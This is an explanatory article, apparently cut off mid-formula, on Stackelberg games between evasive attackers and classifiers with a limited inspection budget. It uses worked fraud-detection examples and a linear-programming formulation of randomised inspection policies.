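# Stackelberg games between evasive attackers and classifiers with a limited inspection budget

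## What are an audit-constrained classifier and a Stackelberg game?

An audit-constrained classifier is a program that marks cases as suspicious where people have time to check only some of them. Banks use these programs to detect card fraud, and network operators use them to detect break-ins. A Stackelberg game is a mathematical model of a contest between two players, in which the leader fixes a strategy first and the follower sees it before choosing. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, traces the name to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who changed Cournot's model so that firms choose their output one after another instead of at the same time.

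The game suits the classifier because someone is usually trying to evade it. The defender runs the classifier and chooses which cases to inspect. The attacker wants a harmful case to pass and can change the case's features, which are the measured facts the classifier uses. The defender's inspection budget is the number or share of cases it can inspect in a period. An attacker who knows how the defender allocates that budget can make a harmful case look like one the defender won't inspect.

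### One purchase on its way to an investigator

*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a fraud detection system studied with the payments company Worldline. The system represents each card purchase by 32 features, including the amount and the terminal. A classifier trained on earlier purchases uses these features to estimate the probability that the purchase is fraudulent, called its suspicion score. The system raises 100 alerts a day, a number that reflects cost and how the work is organised. Investigators contact the cardholders to find out whether each flagged purchase was fraud, and the system adds their findings to the training data. If the system picks the purchases with the highest scores, investigators don't check the one ranked 101st.

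Other systems flag every case above a threshold, and then a queue can form. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný use the example of an attacker who guesses passwords to get into a server. The defender decides how many login attempts per second should prompt a person to investigate. If the threshold is too high, the guessing succeeds, and if it is too low, staff spend their time on users who forgot their passwords. The second problem also occurs in card-fraud investigations, where *FAA Framework* (2025) lists alert fatigue among the main difficulties.

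A better classifier would help, but it would not settle which transactions to inspect. In the data of Carcillo and colleagues, about 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, so a hypothetical day with 100,000 transactions would include about 200 frauds. With only 100 inspections, even a perfect classifier would leave half of the frauds uninspected, and someone would still have to choose which ones to inspect.

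Published accuracy figures do not help with that choice either. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports a precision of 80.1% over 1,088 security alerts that customers graded, so about four in five were correct. This is the vendor's own evaluation, though the grades came from 208 organisations. If the same precision holds for a team that receives 500 alerts and can open 50, the team knows that roughly 400 are real but not which 50 to open.

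Investigators usually open the highest scores first, and Carcillo and colleagues therefore measure success by precision among the top-ranked alerts. They also try rules that reserve part of the 100 for cases that are more useful for training the classifier. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) departs further from the ranking. Its fraud experiment starts from 284,807 card transactions, 482 of them fraudulent, and compares several ways of spending a budget on the alerts that one detector produces. One method divides the budget evenly among the types of alert, while another inspects every alert of certain types. The choice of method changes who gets the phone call, even though the detector stays the same.

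The classifier predicts how suspicious a case is, and deciding what to do with the case is a separate operational decision. An inspection policy assigns each possible case a probability of being inspected. For example, "inspect the top 100" assigns a probability of one to the 100 most suspicious cases and zero to the rest.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

A defender can be short of inspections in more than one sense, and the models differ according to which sense they use.

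A cap on inspections is a fixed number, such as Worldline's 100 alerts a day. Every case that staff open counts toward the cap, whether guilty or innocent.

A defender who pays for each inspection can always pay for another. If an inspection costs €20, the defender keeps inspecting as long as the next one prevents more than €20 of expected loss, so a wave of fraud leads to more inspections. Under a cap, the defender can't exceed the limit, so the same wave leaves more cases waiting. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) mention a cost per inspection in their example of a hospital that pays people to audit employees' access to patient records, but their formal model uses a cap that lets the auditor check only one of *n* targets. Lisý and colleagues instead penalize the defender for each false alarm and each missed attack, without limiting the number of alarms.

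A cap on the false-alarm rate limits the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm. The defender meets the cap by setting the classifier's operating point, the score threshold that triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but usually lets more attacks through. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. A cap of 0.1% allows 100 false alarms a day when there are 100,000 harmless purchases and 200 when there are 200,000, in addition to correct alarms. If the number of investigators stays the same, a defender can meet the cap and still have twice as many alarms as it can inspect.

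In practice, inspections are often capped because each one has a drawback. In *Game Theory for Security*, An and Tambe give the example of deep packet inspection, in which a monitoring system examines the contents of network traffic. Each examination slows the network, so the system may examine only a fraction of the packets.

### The terms of the game

Evasion means changing the features of a harmful case, at some loss to the attacker, so that it is less likely to be caught. The password guesser evades by dropping to a rate just under the threshold, which means he tries fewer passwords. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) point out in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* that traditional methods of building classifiers rely on the assumption that data in use will resemble the training data, and that an attacker who alters his cases breaks this assumption.

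A small example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining terms. Each day a bank's classifier flags one large purchase and one small one, and the bank can inspect only one of them. A fraudster can commit either a large fraud, worth €300 to him, or a small one, worth €100, but he gets nothing if the bank inspects his purchase.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other player's strategy. If the bank always inspects the large purchase, the fraudster's best response is the small fraud, which earns him €100 every time.

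A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. If the bank inspects the large purchase with probability 75% and the small one with probability 25%, the large fraud passes a quarter of the time and earns €75 on average. The small fraud passes three quarters of the time and also earns €75 on average. With the same single inspection, any fixed rule would let the fraudster earn more.

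In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The example would be zero-sum if the bank lost only what the fraudster took. The rest of the example assumes that a large fraud also costs the bank €200 in complaints and paperwork, so the bank loses €500 when the fraudster gains €300, and the game is not zero-sum.

Commitment means that the defender fixes a policy in advance and does not deviate from it after the attacker responds. The bank commits when it writes the 75% into its software and leaves it there, whatever fraudsters do.

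A Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best committed strategy, given that the follower will best respond, together with that response. Here the bank inspects the large purchase 75% of the time, the fraudster commits the small fraud, and the bank loses €75 a day on average. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, write the general version for any number of targets. If *c* is the probability that the defender covers a target, an attacker who goes for that target expects

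*c* × (his payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (his payoff if not covered).

The defender's expected payoff has the same formula, but with the defender's payoffs. The attacker chooses the target where his expected payoff is highest. The defender sets the coverage probabilities, within its resources, to maximize its own expected payoff at that target.

The bank can gain by committing to its inspection probabilities in advance, even if the probabilities themselves don't change. Suppose the bank and the fraudster instead choose at the same time. The standard solution is then a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the other. The bank still inspects the large purchase 75% of the time, but the fraudster must now attempt the large fraud one time in six, because if he never did, the bank would have no reason to inspect large purchases. The bank's average loss rises from €75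 to about €83. Von Stengel proves a similar result for inspectors who must spread their visits over time. An inspector who announces the inspection probabilities uses the same ones as an inspector who doesn't, but does better because the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain.

In other games commitment changes what the leader does. Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, use this standard example, where each cell holds the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

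| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets more from up than from down whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays up, the follower answers with left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to down, the follower answers with right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing up with probability 49% and down with 51%, right is still the follower's better answer, and the leader's average rises to 2.49. At exactly 50% each, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader averages 2.5 only if the follower chooses right.

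### Ties go to the defender

The bank's fraudster is in the same position. At 75% he expects €75 from either fraud, but the bank loses €75 if he picks the small one and €125 if he picks the large one. By convention he picks the small one because it is better for the defender, and researchers call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

The justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can break them itself at almost no cost. If the bank inspects large purchases 76% of the time, the large fraud is worth €72 to the fraudster and the small one €76, so he chooses the small one and the bank loses €76. At 75.1%, it loses €75.10. The bank can get as close to €75 as it likes, but without the assumption it would have no best policy, because it could always do slightly better. Korzhyk and colleagues say they make the assumption so that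 the optimum is well defined. The argument requires an attacker who can tell €75.10 from €74.70, and a defender who doubts that would do well to leave a wider margin.

### Why the defender moves first

An inspection policy stays in force while attackers come and go, so an attacker can usually study it before he acts. Lisý and colleagues note that when the classifier is public, he may run his own copy to check that his attack passes. Blocki and colleagues consider both an attacker who learns the audit strategy by surveillance and a defender who publishes it. They also appeal to the computer security principle that a good mechanism should protect even when everyone knows how it works. In arms control, the inspector's openness is part of the arrangement. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that the inspector notifies the other side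 of the safeguards procedures.

In all these cases, the attacker learns the probabilities but not the result of today's draw. The fraudster knows that the bank inspects large purchases 75% of the time, but he cannot know whether it will inspect his.

Moving second also reduces what the attacker has to know. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that he needs to know only the defender's policy and his own payoffs, whereas in a simultaneous game he would have to work out the policy from the defender's payoffs. They also note that the assumption that he observes the policy is weaker where measures are hard to see, as with undercover officers, because an attacker may decide that finding out is not worthwhile and act without looking.

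### Where the model comes from

Inspection games are the oldest of its sources. In *Inspection Games* (1995), Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir date them to work on arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. In Melvin Dresher's version, which von Stengel generalises, an inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the visits as they happen. If getting caught ends the game and carries no further penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of dates equally likely. With three visits in twelve months, the first month then has a one in four chance of a visit. In 1966, Michael Maschler added an inspector who commits to a strategy in advance.

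Four decades later, airports began to use the same idea. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, cite Conitzer and Sandholm's 2006 paper among the earlier work on how hard it is to compute the best strategy to commit to. Security games, in which a defender with limited resources covers some of a list of targets, use such computations. An and Tambe describe the first systems. ARMOR has randomised vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since August 2007, IRIS has scheduled US air marshals since October 2009, and PROTECT has planned Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. One argument for the software was that people are bad at making unpredictable schedules. Audit games later added a punishment that the defender can set.

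Machine learning researchers study the problem as adversarial classification, which Vorobeychik and Li, in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, define as the task of telling good inputs from malicious ones when the adversary can manipulate the inputs. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had treated it as a game in 2004. The attacker composes a case out of features instead of choosing from a short list of roads or flights. If each of Worldline's 32 features took only two values, there would be more than four billion possible cases.

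Bo Li and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik combined these lines of work in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015). They criticised earlier adversarial learning for ignoring operational constraints, such as an inspection budget, and for allowing only deterministic decisions. They use learning to infer the attacker's preferences, and handle evasion, the constraints and any randomising in a separate operational decision.

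## How does the size of the inspection budget change where an attacker hides?

A defender with few inspections can inspect only the cases that would hurt it most, so the attacker's best disguise depends on the number of inspections. The example in this section uses invented numbers and is small enough to solve by hand.

Each day the defender receives 1,000 cases, which its classifier sorts into three patterns. The classifier can't distinguish between cases with the same pattern. The attacker has one attack to make and can give it the features of any pattern. Pattern A is close to what he would do if nobody were checking. Pattern B is milder and earns him less, and pattern C is so similar to ordinary traffic that it earns him very little. If the defender inspects his attack, the attacker earns nothing.

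| Pattern | Cases per day | Worth of an uninspected attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 6 |
| C | 600 | 2 |

The defender wants to minimize the attacker's payoff, as in a zero-sum game. The example also ignores the attack's effect on the workload, so pattern A has 100 cases whether or not the attacker uses it. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) makes the same simplification for a hospital's patient records. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts, so a few real violations would hardly change the number of alerts.

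### What to do with 100 inspections

With 100 inspections, the defender could inspect every A. The attacker would then choose B, which nobody inspects, and earn 6.

The defender can do better. Let *q*A, *q*B and *q*C be the probabilities of inspecting a case of each pattern. The attacker will choose the largest of

10(1 − *q*A), 6(1 − *q*B) and 2(1 − *q*C),

and the defender wants to make that largest number as small as possible while keeping to its budget:

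100*q*A + 300*q*B + 600*q*C ≤ 100.

The easiest method is to pick a payoff and work out how many inspections are needed to hold the attacker to it. For a payoff of 5, the defender must inspect at least half of the A cases (10 × 1/2 = 5) and at least one in six of the B cases (6 × 5/6 = 5). It can ignore C, which is worth only 2 even when uninspected. These minimums come to 50 inspections of A and 50 of B, which use the whole budget. Any payoff below 5 would require more inspections of both A and B, so 5 is the best the defender can do.

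The defender randomly selects 50 of the day's A cases and 50 of its B cases to inspect. If staff inspected the first 50 of each instead, the attacker would avoid inspection by waiting until later in the day.

When the defender inspected every A, 60 of the inspections were wasted, because inspecting the first 40 cuts the worth of A to 6, and at that point the attacker has no reason to prefer it to B. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) prove in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* that, in security games in general, extra coverage of a target that isn't among the attacker's best options affects neither side's payoff. The better policy puts 10 of those 60 inspections into A and 50 into B, which lowers the attacker's payoff from 6 to 5.

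The same problem comes up when people lie to get a benefit. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider an agency that pays applicants according to what they report and can audit only some of them. One of the agency's possible aims is to minimise the most that anyone could gain by lying, subject to a cap on the expected number of audits. To leave a lie worth exactly *u*, the agency audits that claim with probability

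(payment − *u*) / penalty.

If the penalty equals the payment, a liar who gets caught ends up with nothing, as in the example. With a payment of 10 and *u* = 5, the formula gives the same one half. Das and colleagues solve their version with a linear program, whose general form is given in the next section, but they note that a simpler method called water-filling also works. For the three patterns, this method assigns inspections to the most valuable disguise until it is worth no more than the next one, then to both so that their values fall together, and so on until the inspections run out.

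### The payoff for every budget

The same reasoning works for any budget *b*. To hold the attacker to a payoff of *v*, the defender needs

- 100(1 − *v*/10) = 100 − 10*v* inspections of A,
- 300(1 − *v*/6) = 300 − 50*v* inspections of B,
- 600(1 − *v*/2) = 600 − 300*v* inspections of C.

To hold the attacker's payoff to *v*, the defender needs to inspect a pattern only if an uninspected attack using it is worth more than *v*. When *v* is between 6 and 10, the defender inspects only A, which requires a budget of *b* = 100 − 10*v*. When *v* is between 2 and 6, it inspects A and B, and adding the budget each requires gives *b* = 400 − 60*v*. Below 2, it inspects all three patterns, and *b* = 1,000 − 360*v*. Solving each equation for *v* gives the attacker's payoff for a given budget.

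| Inspections per day (*b*) | Attacker's payoff | Patterns with no inspections | Drop in payoff from one more inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 10 − *b*/10 | B and C | 0.1 |
| 40 to 280 | (400 − *b*)/60 | C | about 0.017 |
| 280 to 1,000 | (1,000 − *b*)/360 | none | about 0.003 |

With fewer than 40 inspections, the attacker doesn't disguise his attack. He knows that the defender inspects some A cases, but with 20 inspections, attacking as A still earns him 8 on average, while attacking as B would earn him 6. The defender has no reason to inspect B or C, because the attacker uses neither.

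At 40 inspections, A and B are worth the same to the attacker, and from there up to 280 the defender keeps them equal. If A were worth 5.5 to him and B 4.5, he would choose A, and the inspections that lower B from 5.5 to 4.5 would be wasted. The defender could move some of them to A and bring his payoff below 5.5. It can keep doing this until he is indifferent between the two patterns. C still gets no inspections, because even uninspected it is worth only 2 to him, less than he can expect from A or B.

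C becomes as good as the other disguises only at 280 inspections, when the defender inspects 80% of A and two thirds of B, and all three are worth 2 to the attacker. With a larger budget, the defender has to inspect some of each.

Each extra inspection lowers the attacker's payoff by less as the budget grows, because the defender has to reduce the payoff from more patterns at once. A one-point reduction takes 10 inspections for A, 50 for B and 300 for C, because C has 600 cases and one point is half of its value. Below 40 inspections, the defender only needs to inspect A, so each point takes 10 inspections. Between 40 and 280, it must inspect both A and B, which takes 60 per point. After 280, it must inspect all three, which takes 360 per point. The first 280 inspections therefore remove 80% of the attacker's payoff, and the other 720 remove the rest.

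Suppose the defender hires someone who can inspect 36 cases a day. The attacker's payoff falls by 3.6 if the defender could previously inspect 4 cases a day, by 0.6 if it could inspect 100, and by only 0.1 if it could inspect 300.

Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm ORIGAMI sorts the targets by how much the attacker gains from attacking each one uncovered. It then adds them to its policy one at a time, raising the coverage of the earlier ones so that the attacker stays indifferent among them. ORIGAMI uses only the attacker's payoffs, not the defender's losses, but the resulting policy is still the defender's best as long as the defender always prefers to cover the target under attack.

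The three patterns show why the defender's exact losses don't matter. Any policy that uses 100 inspections leaves the attacker at least 5, so he never chooses C, which can't earn him that much. Suppose the defender switches from inspecting half of the A cases and a sixth of the B cases to another policy with the same budget. If the attacker then chooses A, the new policy must inspect at most half of the A cases, because otherwise A would earn him less than 5. For the same reason, if he chooses B, it must inspect at most a sixth of the B cases. Either way, the new policy inspects his chosen disguise no more often than the old one did. The defender therefore can't gain by switching, even if it loses far more from an attack than the attacker earns, provided that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

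### Why inspecting from the top can fail

Most investigators would start with A and work down, which is the right approach when the attacks stay where they are. Suppose the defender knows from customer complaints that on an average day 5 of the A cases, 3 of the B cases and 3 of the C cases are attacks. Suppose also that all the attackers have the payoffs in the example, and that the defender loses what they gain. An inspection then prevents an expected loss of 0.5 for an A case, 0.06 for a B case and 0.01 for a C case. Moving one inspection from A to B would prevent a loss of 0.06 instead of 0.5, so the defender should finish the A cases before opening any others.

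Even when the data are fixed, banks can improve how they choose which transactions to investigate. Vanderschueren and Verdonck (2022), in *A new perspective on classification*, train a model to produce the ranking with the highest expected profit when the capacity to investigate is limited and uncertain. They argue that training a model to predict fraud and then ranking the transactions ignores this capacity, and they report higher profit and precision than with ordinary classification on a wide variety of data sets. But the problem they describe doesn't include a fraudster who changes his transaction after he learns how the bank ranks it.

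Testing both policies on last month's complaint records would lead the defender to choose the wrong one. On those records, the ranking, which inspects every A, leaves losses of 24 a day from the attacks in B and C, while the policy that inspects half of A and a sixth of B leaves losses of 46. But once the 11 attackers learn that every A is inspected, they all move to B and take 6 each, for a total of 66. If they learn the mixed policy instead, they expect to take 5 each, for a total of 55.

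Updating the ranking doesn't fix this, because the attackers can move again after each update. Once they move to B, the new complaints all concern B, so the defender ranks B first and uses its 100 inspections there. The attackers then return to A, which is now uninspected, and take 110.

How much the defender loses by using the ranking depends on the inspection budget. The comparison below assumes that staff finish inspecting one pattern before starting the next, and choose at random within the pattern they can't finish.

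| Inspections per day | Payoff under the best policy | Payoff when staff work down from A |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 6 |
| 100 | 5 | 6 |
| 160 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 280 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 640 | 1 | 1.2 |

The two policies are the same up to 40 inspections. From 40 to 100, working down from A gains nothing, because every new inspection goes to a pattern that the attacker has already abandoned. The same happens between 300 and 400, when staff inspect the remaining B cases while he hides in C. Staff who work down from A need 150 inspections instead of 100 to hold him to 5.

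Yan and colleagues object to ranking types of alert by how much harm a violation could do, because the people who commit the violations can weigh that harm against their chance of getting caught. Classifier thresholds have a similar problem. Lisý and colleagues point out that the standard way of setting one, which minimises the expected loss from errors, is not optimal when an attacker, like the password guesser, tries to avoid detection.

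Inspecting 10% of every pattern is also worse than inspecting every A, because an attack as A is then still worth 9. Even coverage is best only when every disguise is worth the same. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik prove this in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* for a setting where everyone whose reported details score above a threshold gets the same benefit, such as a loan. The best policy gives everyone who could have lied to get over the threshold the same chance of being audited, and skips those whose known details rule out a useful lie. If the defender audited some of these claims less often, those lies would become more attractive, and it should shift audits towards them. The same argument kept A and B equal, but here all the lies start out with the same value.

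### What the example leaves out

The example assigns no penalty to inspections within the defender's budget. But almost all of the 100 daily inspections fall on innocent people, who may have a payment held up or get a worrying phone call. Suppose there is one attack a day and each false alarm carries a penalty of 0.05 for the defender, on the same scale as the payoffs. The first 40 inspections each prevent a loss of 0.1, so they are worth making. The next one prevents a loss of only about 0.017, so the defender should stop at 40 even if its staff have time for 280.

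Attackers may also want different things. A second attacker might be able to use only pattern C but gain 8 from it. Under the policy for 100 inspections, the defender never inspects C, so this attacker would gain 8 every time. Yan and colleagues allow for many potential attackers by adding up the most each could gain, weighted by the probability that he considers attacking. A defender who does this may have to leave one attacker better off to stop another.

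If there are many attackers, they also add to the number of cases the defender has to consider. Fifty attackers using pattern A would raise its cases from 100 to 150, and the defender would need 60 inspections instead of 40 to bring the pattern's worth down to 6. Das and colleagues include this effect in their model, where everyone who lies adds to the number of claims of that type. If the agency has too few audits, every applicant may claim the highest payment, and the best the agency can do is spend all its audits on those claims.

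The model also leaves out penalties. A fine would make an inspected attack a loss for the attacker, so the defender could limit his expected payoff to the same level with fewer inspections.

Finally, the example assumes that inspectors never miss an attack. If they recognise only four out of five, the best the defender can do with 100 inspections is 5.33 instead of 5. With 350, it can inspect every A and five sixths of the B cases, which reduces the value of an attack as either to 2. Further inspections don't help, so the defender would then do better to train its inspectors than to hire more. Even when they open every case, an attack as A gets past them one time in five and is still worth 2.

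## How is the best inspection policy formulated and computed?

Water-filling solves the three-pattern example because all the attackers have the same preferences. In a real system, the classifier uses dozens of features, and a disguise that suits one attacker may be useless to another. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* formulates this general case as a linear program, which is too large to solve directly, so the paper adds two shortcuts.

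The formulas below are a reconstruction of that method. They build on the model in *Cyber Games* (Vorobeychik, 2013), a set of slides for Sandia National Laboratories, and the paper's notation may differ. The numerical examples are invented.

### Prediction and decision as separate jobs

Li and Vorobeychik compute the inspection policy in two steps. They first train a learning algorithm on past cases to estimate *p*(*x*), the probability that a case with features *x* is malicious. They then use *p*(*x*), the budget and a model of how attackers respond to optimise *q*(*x*), the probability that the defender inspects such a case.

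The optimisation step needs only the learner's numerical outputs, so the defender can keep its existing learning algorithm. Vorobeychik suggests naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. If a bank hires more investigators, it recalculates *q* without changing the classifier. Davis (2016), in *Using Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, planned to add such optimisation code to a machine learning system that Sandia was already developing. Davis, Dunlavy and colleagues, in a report with the same title, call the separation of learning from optimisation the project's main conceptual contribution.

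Adjusting a trained classifier is also useful when nobody is trying to evade it. In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) turn a trained classifier into a randomised one that meets system-wide limits, without retraining it. Li and Vorobeychik's optimisation step solves a harder problem because it must account for attackers who learn the policy and change their cases in response.

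To predict how attackers will adapt, the defender has to know what each would do if nobody were checking. In *Adversarial AI* (2016), Vorobeychik infers this from the training data by treating each recorded malicious case as some attacker's ideal attack. This relies on revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they want. The attacker then weighs the chance of getting past the defender against the value he loses by departing from that ideal.

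### The linear program

A linear program chooses the values of some unknowns so as to minimise a weighted sum of them, while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Standard software can solve programs with many thousands of unknowns. The one for inspections uses these known quantities:

- *D*(*x*) is the share of all cases that have features *x*.
- *p*(*x*) is the learned probability that such a case is malicious.
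- *V*(*x*) is what an uninspected attack with features *x* is worth to an attacker who prefers those features.
- *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the share of that value he keeps if he changes the features to *x*′.
- *G*(*x*) is the defender's cost when it inspects a harmless case with features *x*.
- *B* is the inspection budget, as a share of all cases.

In Vorobeychik's slides, *k* equals exp(−*δ* × distance between *x* and *x*′), so an attack loses value as the attacker changes more of it. Changes don't reduce the attack's value if *δ* is zero, but the attack works only in its original form if *δ* is very large.

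An attacker who prefers *x* and disguises his attack as *x*′ can expect *V*(*x*) *k*(*x*, *x*′) (1 − *q*(*x*′)). Let *v*(*x*) stand for the most he can get from any disguise, including no disguise at all. The defender chooses every *q*(*x*) and *v*(*x*) to minimise

Σ *D*(*x*) [ *p*(*x*) *v*(*x*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) *G*(*x*) *q*(*x*) ],

where the sum runs over all patterns *x*, subject to

- *v*(*x*) ≥ *V*(*x*) *k*(*x*, *x*′) (1 − *q*(*x*′)) for every pair *x* and *x*′,
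- Σ *D*(*x*) *q*(*x*) ≤ *B*,
- 0 ≤ *q*(*x*) ≤ 1 for every *x*.

The first part of the sum is the loss from attacks, and the second is the cost of false alarms. The constraints on pairs are the best-response constraints, which keep *v*(*x*) at least as high as the value of the attacker's best disguise. Because the defender is minimising, *v*(*x*) falls until it equals that value. The program therefore accounts for the attacker's choice without specifying which disguise he picks.

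This works because the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, apart from false alarms. If the two amounts differed, the defender would care which disguise each attacker picked. A simple but slow method would then be to solve an optimization program for each possible combination of the attackers' choices and keep the best result. With ten attackers and four possible disguises each, that would mean solving about a million programs.

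In a small example of the program, a bank records two yes-or-no features of each purchase as a two-digit pattern. The first digit is 1 if the purchase is large, and the second is 1 if the card is used abroad. One fraudster prefers large purchases abroad (11), and each feature he changes halves the value of his fraud.

| Pattern | Purchase | Cases per day | Worth of an uninspected fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
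| 11 | large, abroad | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | large, at home | 100 | 4 |
| 01 | small, abroad | 100 | 4 |
| 00 | small, at home | 760 | 2 |

The bank can make 130 inspections a day, and false alarms cost it nothing. It minimises *v*, subject to

- *v* ≥ 8(1 − *q*(11)),
- *v* ≥ 4(1 − *q*(10)),
- *v* ≥ 4(1 − *q*(01)),
- *v* ≥ 2(1 − *q*(00)),
- 40*q*(11) + 100*q*(10) + 100*q*(01) + 760*q*(00) ≤ 130.

The best policy is to inspect 75% of the cases coded 11, half of those coded 10 or 01, and none of those coded 00. That takes 30 + 50 + 50 = 130 inspections, and the fraudster's expected payoff is 2 whatever he does.

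### When some attackers can't adapt

Vorobeychik's slides divide attackers into two kinds. Static attackers reuse tools or templates that already exist and can't change their features, while dynamic attackers can. If all attackers are static, inspecting a case with features *x* saves *p*(*x*)*V*(*x*) on average and costs (1 − *p*(*x*))*G*(*x*). When *V* and *G* are the same for every case, the saving is larger whenever

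*p*(*x*) > *G* / (*G* + *V*).

A bank that loses €297 to a missed fraud and €3 to a false alarm should inspect any purchase with more than a 1% chance of being fraudulent. More generally, Vorobeychik states that a threshold on *p*(*x*) is optimal when attackers are static and there is no budget limit. With a limited budget, the defender drops the cases below the threshold, ranks the rest by *p*(*x*), and inspects from the top until the budget runs out.

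Even a small share of static attackers can shift the best policy back towards the ranking. Suppose some of the small bank's fraudsters are static and can only make large purchases abroad. The bank can inspect every 11 case if it moves ten inspections there from the 10 and 01 cases. Static fraudsters then get 0 instead of 2, while dynamic ones get 2.2 instead of 2. The bank gains from the change if more than one in eleven fraudsters is static. If half are static, the fraudsters' average payoff falls from 2 to 1.1.

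### What past data can get wrong

Treating recorded attacks as ideal attacks is risky if attackers were already evading when the bank recorded them. Suppose that last year the bank inspected every 11 and nothing else, so the fraudster made large purchases at home (10), which are worth 4 to him. The bank mistakes 10 for his preferred pattern and again assumes that each change halves the value. It therefore estimates that 11 and 00 are worth 2 to him and 01 is worth 1.

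With 130 inspections, the linear program's solution is then to inspect about 55% of type-10 cases and 9% of type-11 and type-00 cases, which gives the fraudster a predicted payoff of 1.81. He instead returns to large purchases abroad, where his expected payoff is 7.25. The optimisation is correct for its inputs, but the bank loses about four times as much as it expected. Attacks from before the old policy became known would be a better guide to what the fraudster wants.

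Evasion also changes the traffic. Suppose 20 of the 40 daily cases with pattern 11 are frauds, and all 20 move to pattern 10 once the bank announces its 75% and 50% probabilities. The bank then expects 15 inspections for pattern 11, 60 for pattern 10 and 50 for pattern 01, or 125 in all. The workload falls because a fraudster gives up part of his fraud's value only for a lower chance of inspection. So if the bank measured its traffic before anyone evaded, evasion can leave inspections unused but can't push the expected workload over budget. If it measured the traffic while fraudsters were hiding from an earlier policy, the workload can rise or fall.

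The defender could measure the traffic again after each new policy and solve the program with the new shares. But it should not relearn the attackers' preferences from the same data, because that would repeat the mistake with pattern 10.

### A trillion constraints

The small bank has four patterns. Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of patterns and multiplies the number of pairs by four.

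| Yes-or-no features | Patterns, each with its own *q* | Pairs, each with its own constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1.1 trillion |
| 32 | about 4.3 billion | about 18 quintillion |

Li and Vorobeychik call their linear program intractably large. With 20 features, storing one eight-byte number for each constraint would take almost nine terabytes.

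The linear program needs only one inspection probability per possible case, because an attacker with a single case to submit cares only about the chance that the defender inspects that case. A defender that randomised among all possible classifiers would instead need a probability for each classifier. Loiseau and Roussillon (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, point out that the number of classifiers is exponential in the number of possible cases, which is itself exponential in the number of features. With 20 features, the number of ways to sort all the possible cases into "inspect" and "don't inspect" has more than 315,000 digits.

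One way to shrink the problem is to restrict the policy. Loiseau and Roussillon use threshold classifiers with few parameters. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who change their features to obtain a favourable decision, and uses a linear program to find the best probability distribution over thresholds. If the score has 101 possible values, the program needs to find only about a hundred probabilities, however many features go into the score. However, two cases with the same score always get the same chance of inspection, even if one is much better disguised.

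In the 2013 slides, Vorobeychik instead solves the program for a sample of patterns or for one batch of cases. But an attacker isn't limited to the sample. Suppose the small bank's sample includes 11, 10 and 00 but misses 01, and the bank never inspects patterns outside the sample. The program gives a payoff of about 1.88, but the fraudster can get 4 by making a small purchase abroad. Vorobeychik calls the reliance on a finite or sampled set of patterns problematic and proposes looking for a formula that approximates *q*(*x*), which the 2015 method supplies.

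### Writing the policy as a sum of parities

A parity function looks at some of the features and equals 1 if an even number of them are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The general formula is (−1)^(*s*·*x*), where *s* is a string of zeros and ones that marks the chosen features and *s*·*x* counts how many of those features are 1 in the case *x*. These functions are standard in the study of yes-or-no functions, and Sanyal (2019) defines them in the same way. With two features there are four:

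| Pattern | No features: 1 | First feature: (−1)^x₁ | Second feature: (−1)^x₂ | Both: (−1)^(x₁+x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any inspection policy is a weighted sum of these functions. Take a policy that inspects 00 with probability 0, 01 and 10 with probability 0.5, and 11 with probability 1. It can be written as

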